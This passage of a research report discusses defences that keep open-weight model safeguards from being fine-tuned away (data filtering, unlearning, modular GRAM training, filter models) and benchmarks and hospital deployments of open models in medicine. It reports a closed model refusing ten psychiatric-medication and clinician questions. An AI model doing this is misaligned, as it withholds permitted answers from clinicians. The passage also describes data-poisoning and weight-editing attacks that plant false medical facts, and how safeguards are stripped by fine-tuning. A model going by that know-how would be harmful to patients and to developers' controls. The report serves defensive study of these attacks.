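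Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply, which don't depend on specialist facts. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on how a developer filters, and OpenAI found that its filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.

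Later experiments suggest that filtering can be more precise and works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. In their largest models, filtering made learning medicine take 7,000 times as much computation. Anthropic scored documents for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold, without a significant drop in performance on general tests. *DETER* (2026) explores using the excluded text to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

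### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Tamper-resistant training is a cheaper defence for developers who have already pretrained a model. The developer simulates attacks on the model during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks do less damage, but a real attacker may do something the developer did not simulate. Hossain and colleagues tested five specially protected versions of Llama 3 8B, some trained against simulated attacks, and found an effective attack on each. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

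Unlearning usually trains a finished model to produce useless output on an unwanted subject. One version, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to an unfiltered model, it worked about as well as filtering, as long as nobody changed the weights. It also stopped the model from using a scientific paper in the prompt, which filtering cannot do. But the protection quickly disappeared when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a developer with no interest in biology could remove it by accident. The filtered models' scores did not change under the same training.

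The two methods work better together than separately, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant paper. They also tried adding false biology to the training data to teach the model wrong answers. This had no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false text often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it still taught them the subject's vocabulary and style.

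### Modular training

A filtered model is also less useful to a vaccine researcher. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every group of users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the research company AE Studio and at Anthropic, propose a method called GRAM to get both from a single training run.

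For each sensitive subject, the developer adds a small module to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology text, the training algorithm always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. On general text, the algorithm occasionally switches a module on at random, so that the shared part learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of that specialist knowledge. The developer could keep the complete model for approved users and publish the weights without the virology module.

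Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It kept or removed knowledge of these subjects about as well as separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. It also handled unlabelled text better than filtering did. When half of the training data had no subject labels, filtering let a lot of specialist text through, but much of what GRAM learned from such text still went into the modules. GRAM matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

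The evidence of resistance to tampering is much weaker here than for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted subjects with about half a million tokens of text, one six-hundredth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a determined attacker to recover some of the ability. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between modules.

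Amodei mentioned GRAM in July's reply to the open-weights letter as a promising way to make open models safer, but Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. For a developer that has well-labelled data and only wants to publish one restricted model, ordinary filtering is a simpler way to get the same result. GRAM is more attractive to a company that also wants to sell the unrestricted version. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, the design Kimi K3 uses, by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

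### Separate filter models

A filter model checks the main model's inputs and outputs without changing it. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open-weight filter with 3 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The operator writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence against a protected group. The filter scores how likely the answer is to be yes, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking the message. A bank and a school can use different rules without any retraining. Mistral reports that, in its own comparison, Shieldstral performs as well as filters up to seven times its size.

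A filter that runs separately from the main model mainly helps against accidental loss of safeguards, since anyone running a private copy of the model can leave the filter out. Fine-tuning the model cannot damage the filter, so the filter may still catch requests that a clinic's custom model has stopped refusing. Filters make mistakes, though, and the operator has to write rules that cover the problem. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that customers must run the filter themselves, so a small organisation has one more system to maintain.

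### Why weak tests flatter a defence

An attacker can try many modifications and needs only one to work. If each modification has an independent 5% chance of breaking a defence, the defence will survive one attempt 95% of the time, but will survive 40 attempts only 13% of the time. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, using software that chose new settings based on earlier results. They argue that defences are hard to compare because their developers have used different attacks and scores to test them.

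Results also depend on the strength of the attack. *DETER* cites work in which stronger fine-tuning settings substantially reduced the durability that earlier studies had reported. The encouraging results for GRAM could shrink similarly. Even O'Brien and colleagues' tests show only that the attacks they tried failed within 10,000 steps.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A heavily modified model may agree to everything and answer badly, so Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. Paramkusham first reported that legal training had made Llama comply with 70% of harmful requests. The corrected figure was 10.2%, because the scoring program had looked for refusals with straight apostrophes and missed those where Llama wrote "I can't" with a curly one.

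### The gaps that matter most

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, covering training data, tamper-resistant training, evaluation, staged release and ways to trace models. Some of the proposed solutions would be useful only in special cases. For example, a developer could in theory release an encrypted model that works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

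The most important gap for deliberate misuse is that no tamper-resistant defence exists against models that look up what they don't know. Human experts search for technical information better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. The test by O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the right paper, so the model didn't have to do the difficult work of finding and judging papers. If a filtered model does that work badly, filtering protects much more than the test suggests.

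It is also unclear whether tamper resistance can do more than inconvenience an attacker. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Whether tamper resistance stops anyone then depends on how hard the training text is to obtain. Researchers could study this by comparing how much a model learns from expert collections with how much it learns from text an amateur could gather.

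The main gap in addressing accidental loss of safeguards is testing. Hugging Face hosts far more custom models than anyone can check, and many builders lack both the time and the skill to test their own. Automatically running a cheap standard test on each upload would catch the worst cases, though it would miss models that companies never publish.

Developers rarely publish evidence on whether their safeguards survive modification. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of deliberately modifying the weights. The others may have run such tests without publishing them, but a regulator whose rules depended on the strength of a model's safeguards would have had almost no public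 evidence to use.

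## Clinical tests of open models

Custom models could be especially valuable in medicine, but a wrong answer there can injure someone. In 2026 the best open models matched the best closed ones on some written medical tests and fell well short on others. Very few researchers have tested open models in randomised trials. Further training on medical text has improved some models and made others worse.

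### Examination questions and written cases

The easiest test to run is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. Open models have done well on these for some time. Tordjman and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 answered 92% of questions from the American licensing examination correctly, compared with 95% for OpenAI's o1.

A high score on a medical examination shows broad medical knowledge but is weak evidence that a model can provide safe care. Examination questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of answers, while in practice a patient may forget to mention the most important symptom and the doctor has no list to choose from.

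A model may also have seen the test questions during training. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on the training questions of standard benchmarks raised their accuracy, but also made them much more likely to reproduce answer options that the researchers had removed. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) checked about 600,000 training examples against their tests and discarded 4,197 that overlapped, nearly all from public question collections.

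Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. *PeruMedQA* (2025), a set of Peruvian medical examinations, lists results for the older medical model Meditron-7B on eleven radiology and urology exam papers. The model answered 82 of 392 questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve with five options per question.

Written cases are harder because the model has to come up with the diagnosis. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 70 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Two physicians graded its lists of possible diagnoses, which included the right one in 49 cases (70%), compared with 45 (64%) for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The difference of four cases could easily be chance (P = 0.35), and the 95% confidence interval for Llama's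 score alone runs from about 58% to 79%. Llama did equally well on 22 cases published after its pretraining ended, so it had probably not just memorised the answers.

Sandmann and colleagues, writing in Nature Medicine in 2025, also found that DeepSeek's models did as well as closed models such as GPT-4o, and sometimes better, on 125 written cases. But all these cases came with the useful findings already collected, and collecting them is much of a doctor's work.

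### Graded conversations

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests whether a model gives good advice in conversation. It contains 5,000 artificial health conversations, and physicians wrote the marking criteria for each. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and another language model decides whether the reply meets it. The score for a conversation is

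points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

and the model's overall score is the average across conversations.

If a parent asks about a baby's fever, a reply might earn 10 points for advising a doctor's visit that day, 6 for explaining how to take the temperature and 4 for plain language, but lose 8 for recommending a dangerous dose of medicine. A reply that did all four would score (10 + 6 + 4 − 8) ÷ 20, or 60%. This is close to the best models' average, so a reply can get a respectable score despite a serious mistake.

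OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two open models, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, scored 57.6% on HealthBench, compared with 59.8% for OpenAI's closed model o3 and 32.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote the test and trained all three models, so an independent comparison is more useful.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on mental health. Three clinicians helped select 610 relevant conversations from HealthBench, and language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded the replies of 20 models. The table shows some of the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals.

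| Model | Weights | All 610 conversations | 119 hard conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 62.7 (60.6–64.7) | 40.8 (36.6–45.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 62.4 (60.5–64.3) | 40.4 (35.7–45.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 62.0 (59.8–64.1) | 41.5 (36.6–46.3) |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 56.8 (54.5–59.1) | 31.0 (25.0–36.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 55.4 (53.1–57.7) | 31.4 (26.7–36.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 44.6 (41.9–47.1) | 17.7 (12.7–23.2) |
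| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 44.1 (41.6–46.3) | 18.1 (13.4–23.1) |

The top three models are effectively tied. Qwen3-8B, which runs on a laptop, did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K3 scored 5.9 points lower than the older Kimi K2.6, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored lower than their predecessors. A hospital therefore can't assume that a newer model gives better advice. The three graders ranked the models almost identically, although some marked more harshly than others.

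Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians. No open model refused any. The refusals lowered Opus 5's average score by only about a point, but they may matter more than that to a clinician who needs an answer.

Open models did worse on women's health. In *WHBench* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, scored 61.3% (58.6–63.9), while Claude Opus 4.6, a closed one, scored 72.1% (69.6–74.4). Their harm rates were 44.0% and 12.8%. But GPT-5.4, which is also closed, had a harm rate of 47.5% despite an overall score of 66.8%. A buyer would learn more from the harm rate than from the overall score or from whether the weights are public.

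### Simulated consultations

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can gather the information they need. Clinicians wrote its 333 cases. In each case, a language model plays the patient, and the model under test has 32 turns to ask questions, order examinations and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must get the diagnosis right, cover every essential question, complete every required step and break none of the rules for the case. A typical case has four essential questions and five required steps.

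| Model | Weights | Correct diagnosis | All required steps | Essential questions covered | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 77.2% | 48.7% | 84.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 24.9% | 10.8% | 30.8% | 4.8% |

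Opus 5 diagnosed nine in ten patients correctly but completed the whole assessment for fewer than three in ten. An evaluation that scored only the diagnosis would not detect lucky guesses made without ordering the necessary tests.

Kimi K2.6 came close to the leaders. Its pass rate is hard to distinguish from GPT-6 Astra's, because with 333 cases and one attempt at each, the margin of error is about five points either way. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the right diagnosis 63.9% of the time when given all the patient's details at once, but only 29.4% of the time when it had to ask for them. Some of that drop may reflect trouble with the test's tools and turn limit rather than poor medical judgement. Even so, a clinic that wanted the model to interview patients would greatly overestimate its performance if it relied on the score from written cases.

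### Real patient records

Retrospective studies give a model the records of past patients and compare its answers with what specialists consider correct. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 50 records from ten Chinese hospitals. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot each diagnosed 30 of 47 usable cases correctly (64%, with a confidence interval from about 50% to 76%), but the sample was too small to rule out a large difference between them. Both models extracted facts from discharge summaries with 97.7% accuracy, and Copilot was slightly better at summarising (87.5% against 83.5%). The models were almost two years old when the study was published in November 2026.

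*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of more recent models. The test used the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, at two hospitals in Guangzhou. Each of 30 models, 26 of them open-weight, made decisions at up to six stages of care, from the first examinations to follow-up, using only what doctors knew at the time. An automated grader checked the answers against 17,688 criteria, which specialists had designed and reviewed. When three physicians marked 108 of the answers, they agreed with the grader on 80% of criteria and with one another on 84%.

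GPT-5.1 made the best decisions overall, scoring 85.6 out of 100. At the larger hospital, it scored 85.1 and Alibaba's open Qwen3.6-27B scored 78.9. Qwen ranked third at both hospitals, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 and the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is small enough to run on one H100 GPU. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that much larger open models were highly competitive with closed models at answering questions about patient records. These models often needed more than 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the team had to use them through an API.

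The models' scores depended heavily on the phase of care. They ranged from 56.8 to 94.7 for diagnosis, which can often be made from a pathology report. No model scored above 56.0 for staging, which means working out how far the cancer has spread. The models got nearly half of the decision criteria for staging wrong. A wrong stage can lead to too much treatment or too little.

Averages also hid safety failures. Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.1 for safety in staging, yet it broke at least one safety requirement in 90.8% of cases. A case has four or five such requirements on average, so a model that breaks one in every case still scores about 80.

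The wording of the question also affected the models' answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked only for an assessment and the next step, decisions got worse in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist improved decisions slightly in most models, but 28 of them then made more claims that the records did not support. Busy doctors often ask short questions, so a hospital should test a model with the questions its staff ask. These error rates do not measure harm to patients, because nobody treated a patient on a model's advice.

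### Trials with clinicians and patients

Randomised trials can show whether using a model changes care, but they are very rare. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found 84 randomised trials among 11,628 medical publications on language models. Of the 58 that named a model in the title or abstract, 62% tested one that its developer had stopped updating. Of the other 22 trials, 11 named GPT-4 and four named DeepSeek.

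Four randomised trials seem to have tested open models, though some may have used DeepSeek's own online service instead of a copy on a hospital's computers. This count does not cover their results, and four trials are too few to tell whether open models are safer or less safe than closed ones in practice.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the outdated evidence mainly to researchers' choice of model, because trials that named a current model family were no further behind than other studies. They suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. For open models, a useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to work as usual, with an open model, or with a closed model, and count missed diagnoses and treatment errors.

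Studies that ask people to rate answers are easier to run than clinical tests but don't replace them. In *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals’ Q&A capabilities*, DeepSeek's answers to questions about intensive care got a median rating of 4 out of 5 for family satisfaction, and clinicians' answers got 3. Ratings for accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. The study made five such comparisons, so the difference in satisfaction (P = 0.044) may be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would only show that families preferred DeepSeek's answers.

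### Whether medical training helps

Developers have made dozens of medical models by training general ones further on medical text. The Swiss university EPFL created Meditron, and Google built MedGemma from its general Gemma models. Developers usually report that their medical models score better than the originals, but independent comparisons have been less favourable.

Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. On questions about clinical notes, with three solved examples in the prompt, the medical version did better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. A shorter version, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), tested seven of these models, mostly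 on examination questions, and found gains in only 12.1% of comparisons. Jeong and colleagues suggest that good general models already contain a lot of medical knowledge, so further training on medical text adds little.

That explanation fits some newer results. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models draw conclusions from a group of medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but the difference was not significant when they had the source material. A hospital that can supply the relevant guideline with each question may therefore gain little from a medical model. The case for a medical model is stronger for images. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the general model Qwen3 VL 4B did better on text-based tests of medical knowledge, but MedGemma did better on every imaging task.

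For MeditronFO, EPFL's latest project, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six general models, including Switzerland's Apertus, on 534,000 questions and answers. They took some questions from public collections and used gpt-oss-120b to write others based on clinical guidelines and invented cases. The model also wrote the answers. Four clinicians helped write the instructions for generating the questions. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

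| Test | Apertus before | Apertus after | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five medical tests | 48.4 | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| HealthBench | 39.4 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 35.7 | 40.3 | 48.1 |

Adjusting for reply length removes about half of the HealthBench gain, because longer replies meet more criteria. The rest is a real improvement, though Apertus still scored below a much smaller model. The same training produced no clear gain on multiple-choice tests for Gemma 3 or for either of two European models, and it made four of the six models worse at general tasks. Most of that loss came from an instruction-following test, on which scores fell by 18 to 31 points, a drop that a clinic needing reports in a fixed format would notice.

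The computing was probably cheap. If the examples average 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data with the largest model would take about 156 H100-hours by the usual rule for estimating training compute, or $470 at $3 an hour. This excludes several attempts at many of the answers, the clinicians' time and all the testing. Checking the data is also expensive. A clinician rejected 10 of 60 sampled items in an earlier version of the dataset.

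Medical training can also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) tested three small medical models and three general ones of broadly similar size on 200 real patient questions. Total risk was about the same for both groups. Two of the medical models mentioned high-risk drugs less often but made more overconfident claims, while the third, trained on clinical instructions, gave less dosing advice without becoming more overconfident. However, the three automated graders agreed poorly on high-risk drugs and overconfidence, the two categories behind the main result, so clinicians need to check that result.

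Training on a procedure may help more than training on medical text. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the small general model Qwen3-4B on 1,235 successful consultations by leading models. On 50 new cases, its coverage of essential questions rose from 40% to 78%. Its pass rate rose from 0% to 8%, and the confidence interval for that gain was 2 to 15 points. This is progress, but a model that fails 92% of consultations is not ready for patients. A later version also produced some garbled sentences, even in a case it passed.

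Choosing a good general model often matters more than choosing one specialised for medicine. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of treatment decisions, the general model Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.7, while the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B, which is older and slightly larger, scored 69.3. Another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, had the lowest overall score of all 30 models, at 29.8.

### Invented facts and unequal performance

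Models often state things about a patient that are not in the record. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up cases, the median model made at least one unsupported claim about half the time. A doctor who had not read the notes could easily believe one model's answer about side effects, which reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed and advised interrupting radiotherapy.

Yang and colleagues studied invented references by asking models to write persuasive false health claims with citations. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 49 of 50 cases and the reasoning version of Copilot in 35. DeepSeek-V3 invented 73% of its references and Copilot 39%. Because the models were asked for misinformation, these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

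Performance also varies by language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on general knowledge questions in 14 languages. The larger model scored 85.9% in Spanish, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. The smaller one, which runs on much cheaper hardware, scored 81.2% in Spanish and 50.1% in Yoruba. The closed model o3 scored only 13 points lower in Yoruba than in Spanish. If medical questions follow the same pattern, open models would be least reliable in languages such as Yoruba, whose speakers include some of the people who most need a free model.

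Models can also give patients different advice because of who they are. In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only details about the patient, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended advanced scans more often for wealthy patients, and mental health assessments more often for some minority groups. Both open and closed models did this. A hospital can run the same check on its own model by altering one detail in a few hundred old cases.

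### Planted misinformation

Someone could deliberately insert false medical claims into a language model's training data. Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, by training models on a large public text collection after replacing a small part of it with medical misinformation. Clinicians judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Replacing just 0.001% of the text made harmful answers more common.

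The altered models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, probably because these cover so many topics that a few errors about one vaccine or drug hardly affect the total. Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught about 92% of the harmful content. A hospital could run such a check on any model, open or closed.

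This attack does not require open weights. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that language models learn mainly from public sources such as web pages, which an attacker can add to. Developers of closed models use these sources too. Open weights allow a more direct method. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes changing 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, again without reducing its performance on other medical tasks. Anyone could publish a model altered this way under a reassuring name. A hospital can guard against this by downloading the model from its developer and checking that the file matches the original, but that doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on false text.

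Openness also makes faults easier to find. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studied how models yield to users' false medical claims. It used five open-weight models so that the researchers could keep the same versions through 1.2 million trials and read all of the models' written reasoning. Tracing a model's factual error to its source requires the training data as well as the weights.

Errors in training data are hard to find even when the data is published. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two language models inspect training examples that a clinician had already reviewed, and the models found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. Open weights make faults easier both to insert and to find, but an attacker needs to alter only one copy, while finding the fault requires someone with time and medical knowledge.

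## Open models in hospitals and clinics

Hundreds of Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025, when researchers had published almost nothing about how those models performed on clinical cases. Hospitals elsewhere seem to have adopted open models more cautiously, often to keep patient records on site. Privacy is usually a better reason than cost to run a model locally, since few hospitals have enough work to make their own server cheaper than an API. It is much less clear whether patients benefit, because most reports give installation counts or staff estimates of time saved.

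### One patient note by two routes

A doctor might want a model to turn the notes from a five-day hospital stay into a discharge summary, the letter that tells the patient's family doctor what happened.

If a hospital uses a closed model through an API, its software sends patients' notes from the records system to the provider. Encryption protects the notes in transit, but the provider's computers have to decrypt them before the model can process them. Depending on the contract, the provider may store the request and the reply for some weeks to check for abuse, and its staff may read requests that a filter flags. Business contracts with the large AI companies usually rule out training on the customer's data, whereas many consumer accounts allow it by default.

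In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires the hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient records on its behalf. The agreement limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to report leaks. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. The hospital remains responsible for the notes, the provider may process them only on the hospital's documented instructions, and sending them outside the European Economic Area requires further legal safeguards. The same rules apply if a hosting company runs an open model for the hospital.

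If the hospital runs the model on its own server, the notes and the summary stay on its internal network. No AI company receives the notes, so the hospital needs no contract with one. It must still assess the risks, report breaches and control who can see the records. A contractor who maintains the server and can read the notes needs the same kind of agreement as an API provider.

Running a model locally also makes the hospital responsible for security, which many hospitals handle badly. A neglected local server can easily be a greater risk than a well-run API with a strict contract. The server may log every request, creating a second copy of patient records that the main system's access controls do not cover. Some popular programs for running models, including vLLM, accept requests without a password unless an administrator sets one. A model fine-tuned on patient notes may reproduce parts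 of them, so the hospital has to guard the new weights as carefully as the notes.

A hospital can also use a closed model within its own secure data environment. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a test of this approach with GPT-4 at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

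For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first hospital announced a DeepSeek system on 10 February 2025, and 33 had done so within a month. By late June, 48 hospitals had announced 58 systems. At least 64% of these ran privately rather than on a public service. Hospitals intended 60% of the systems to help with diagnosis, 50% with clinical documents and 40% with recommending treatment.

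*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists Peking Union Medical College Hospital and Peking University First Hospital as running the full DeepSeek R1 model locally. The model has 671 billion parameters, so even at 4 bits per weight it needs at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Wider counts of hospitals using DeepSeek include smaller institutions. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) put the number at at least 300 hospitals by early March 2025, and The Wire China cited a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. The Star's article also reported a warning in the medical journal JAMA from Chinese researchers, who feared that DeepSeek's "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could harm patients and that the rush to install it endangered privacy. One of them, the ophthalmologist Wong Tien-yin, told The Wire China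 that a tragic accident could set back the use of AI in medicine by years.

Jiang and colleagues' findings support the warning. Hospitals mentioned testing 36% of the systems before use, and none explained how. Those that gave figures claimed 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89%. The hospitals may have chosen easier cases or tested for a single disease. Only one hospital said it held the doctor responsible for the final decision. Others may have set similar rules or run tests without publishing them.

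Doctors do not necessarily use the systems that their hospitals announce. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. About 43% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80% had never used it for clinical documentation. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not represent Chinese doctors. People who answer an online survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues.

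Claims about saved time come almost entirely from the hospitals. A hospital in Xuzhou told The Wire China that automated follow-up calls to patients had cut seven hours of work to ten minutes. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) cites a 40-fold gain in follow-up efficiency. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so this may well be the same claim.

West China Hospital in Chengdu says in China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) that its system wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours. That is about 16 minutes per record, which is plausible if doctors used to write each one from scratch, but only if they now spend little time checking the system's work. The system combines more than ten general models, which the article does not name, so closed models may account for some of the time saved.

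### A local model in Magdeburg

*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a local system in more detail. In March 2025, University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany installed the 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on a server with one H100 GPU. It was a general chat tool for administrators, researchers and clinical staff, so users were responsible for checking the answers they received.

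Of about 1,500 employees in the target group, 322 registered, and 91 of those completed a survey two months after the launch. About 44% said the tool saved them at least half an hour a week, and 60% were extremely or moderately satisfied with the quality of its answers. Twelve people complained of false answers, such as invented references. Administrators mostly used it for letters, while some clinical staff used it for decision support, where a false answer matters more.

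These are respectable results for a free model on one GPU, but they only reflect users' opinions. Nobody timed the work or compared the answers with patient records. Grünig and colleagues, who built the platform, acknowledge that enthusiastic early users were probably more likely to respond.

One argument for running a language model locally is that ChatGPT and similar services train on what users type. This argument is weak when a business contract forbids such training. Stronger reasons are independence from outside suppliers and a way for researchers to process large numbers of patient records directly.

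*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared how well three open models wrote German discharge notes from past patients' records at a Swiss hospital. Mixtral 8×7B, fine-tuned with QLoRA, did better than larger models that relied on prompts. The physicians who graded the notes often disagreed with one another, so even a hospital that tests its model carefully may struggle to decide whether the notes are good enough.

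### API or server

Suppose a hospital processes 200,000 notes a month, each using 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, for a monthly total of 400 million. Grünig and colleagues give typical closed-model prices of €10 to €15 per million output tokens, with input costing a third to a fifth as much. In the table, a closed model costs $12 per million output tokens and $3 per million input tokens. A hosting company is assumed to charge a sixth of that for an open model, roughly the ratio between list prices. The hospital could instead rent two H100 GPUs at late November's market price of $2.95 an hour each and keep them on for a 30-day month.

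| Route | Monthly cost of 200,000 notes | Volume above which two GPUs are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | $2,100 | 809 million tokens, or about 405,000 notes |
| Open model through a hosting company | $350 | 4.9 billion tokens, or about 2.4 million notes |
| Two rented H100s | $4,248 | |

The break-even volume is the monthly cost of the GPUs divided by the API's average price per token. West China Hospital, one of the largest in the world, reported about 92,000 AI-written records a month. That is far below either threshold if its records are of similar length.

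An engineer on $120,000 a year who spends half their time on the server adds $5,000 a month to its cost, which raises the first threshold to about 1.8 billion tokens. Rented GPUs are also in someone else's data centre, so the hospital still needs a contract to protect its patients' data. It has to buy the machines if it wants to keep the notes in the building.

Grünig and colleagues estimate that the server in Magdeburg costs €150 per million tokens over two years, about ten times the price of a public cloud service. They assume that the server runs for 12 hours every working day and generates 25.3 tokens a second. At about 250 working days a year, it would generate about 546 million tokens over the two years, at a total cost of about €82,000.

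That estimate could be too high or too low. The speed it uses appears to be for one reply at a time, but modern inference programs can generate many replies at once, so a busy server could produce tokens much more cheaply. Magdeburg's server probably wasn't busy, though. Each registered user would have had to receive about 3,400 tokens of replies every working day to use its assumed capacity, and more than a third of those surveyed used it less than once a week. The estimate also leaves out maintenance and upgrades.

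The server compares best with the API on cost when the model has to read a lot of text. If each summary required 50,000 tokens of a patient's history, the closed API would cost about $31,000 a month. Two H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model could just about handle the same work if requests arrived evenly day and night. Most hospitals would need more GPUs to meet daytime demand, but even six would cost less than half as much as the API. A hospital should therefore measure how much text its tasks involve before it compares prices.

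### Swahili maternal care in Kenya

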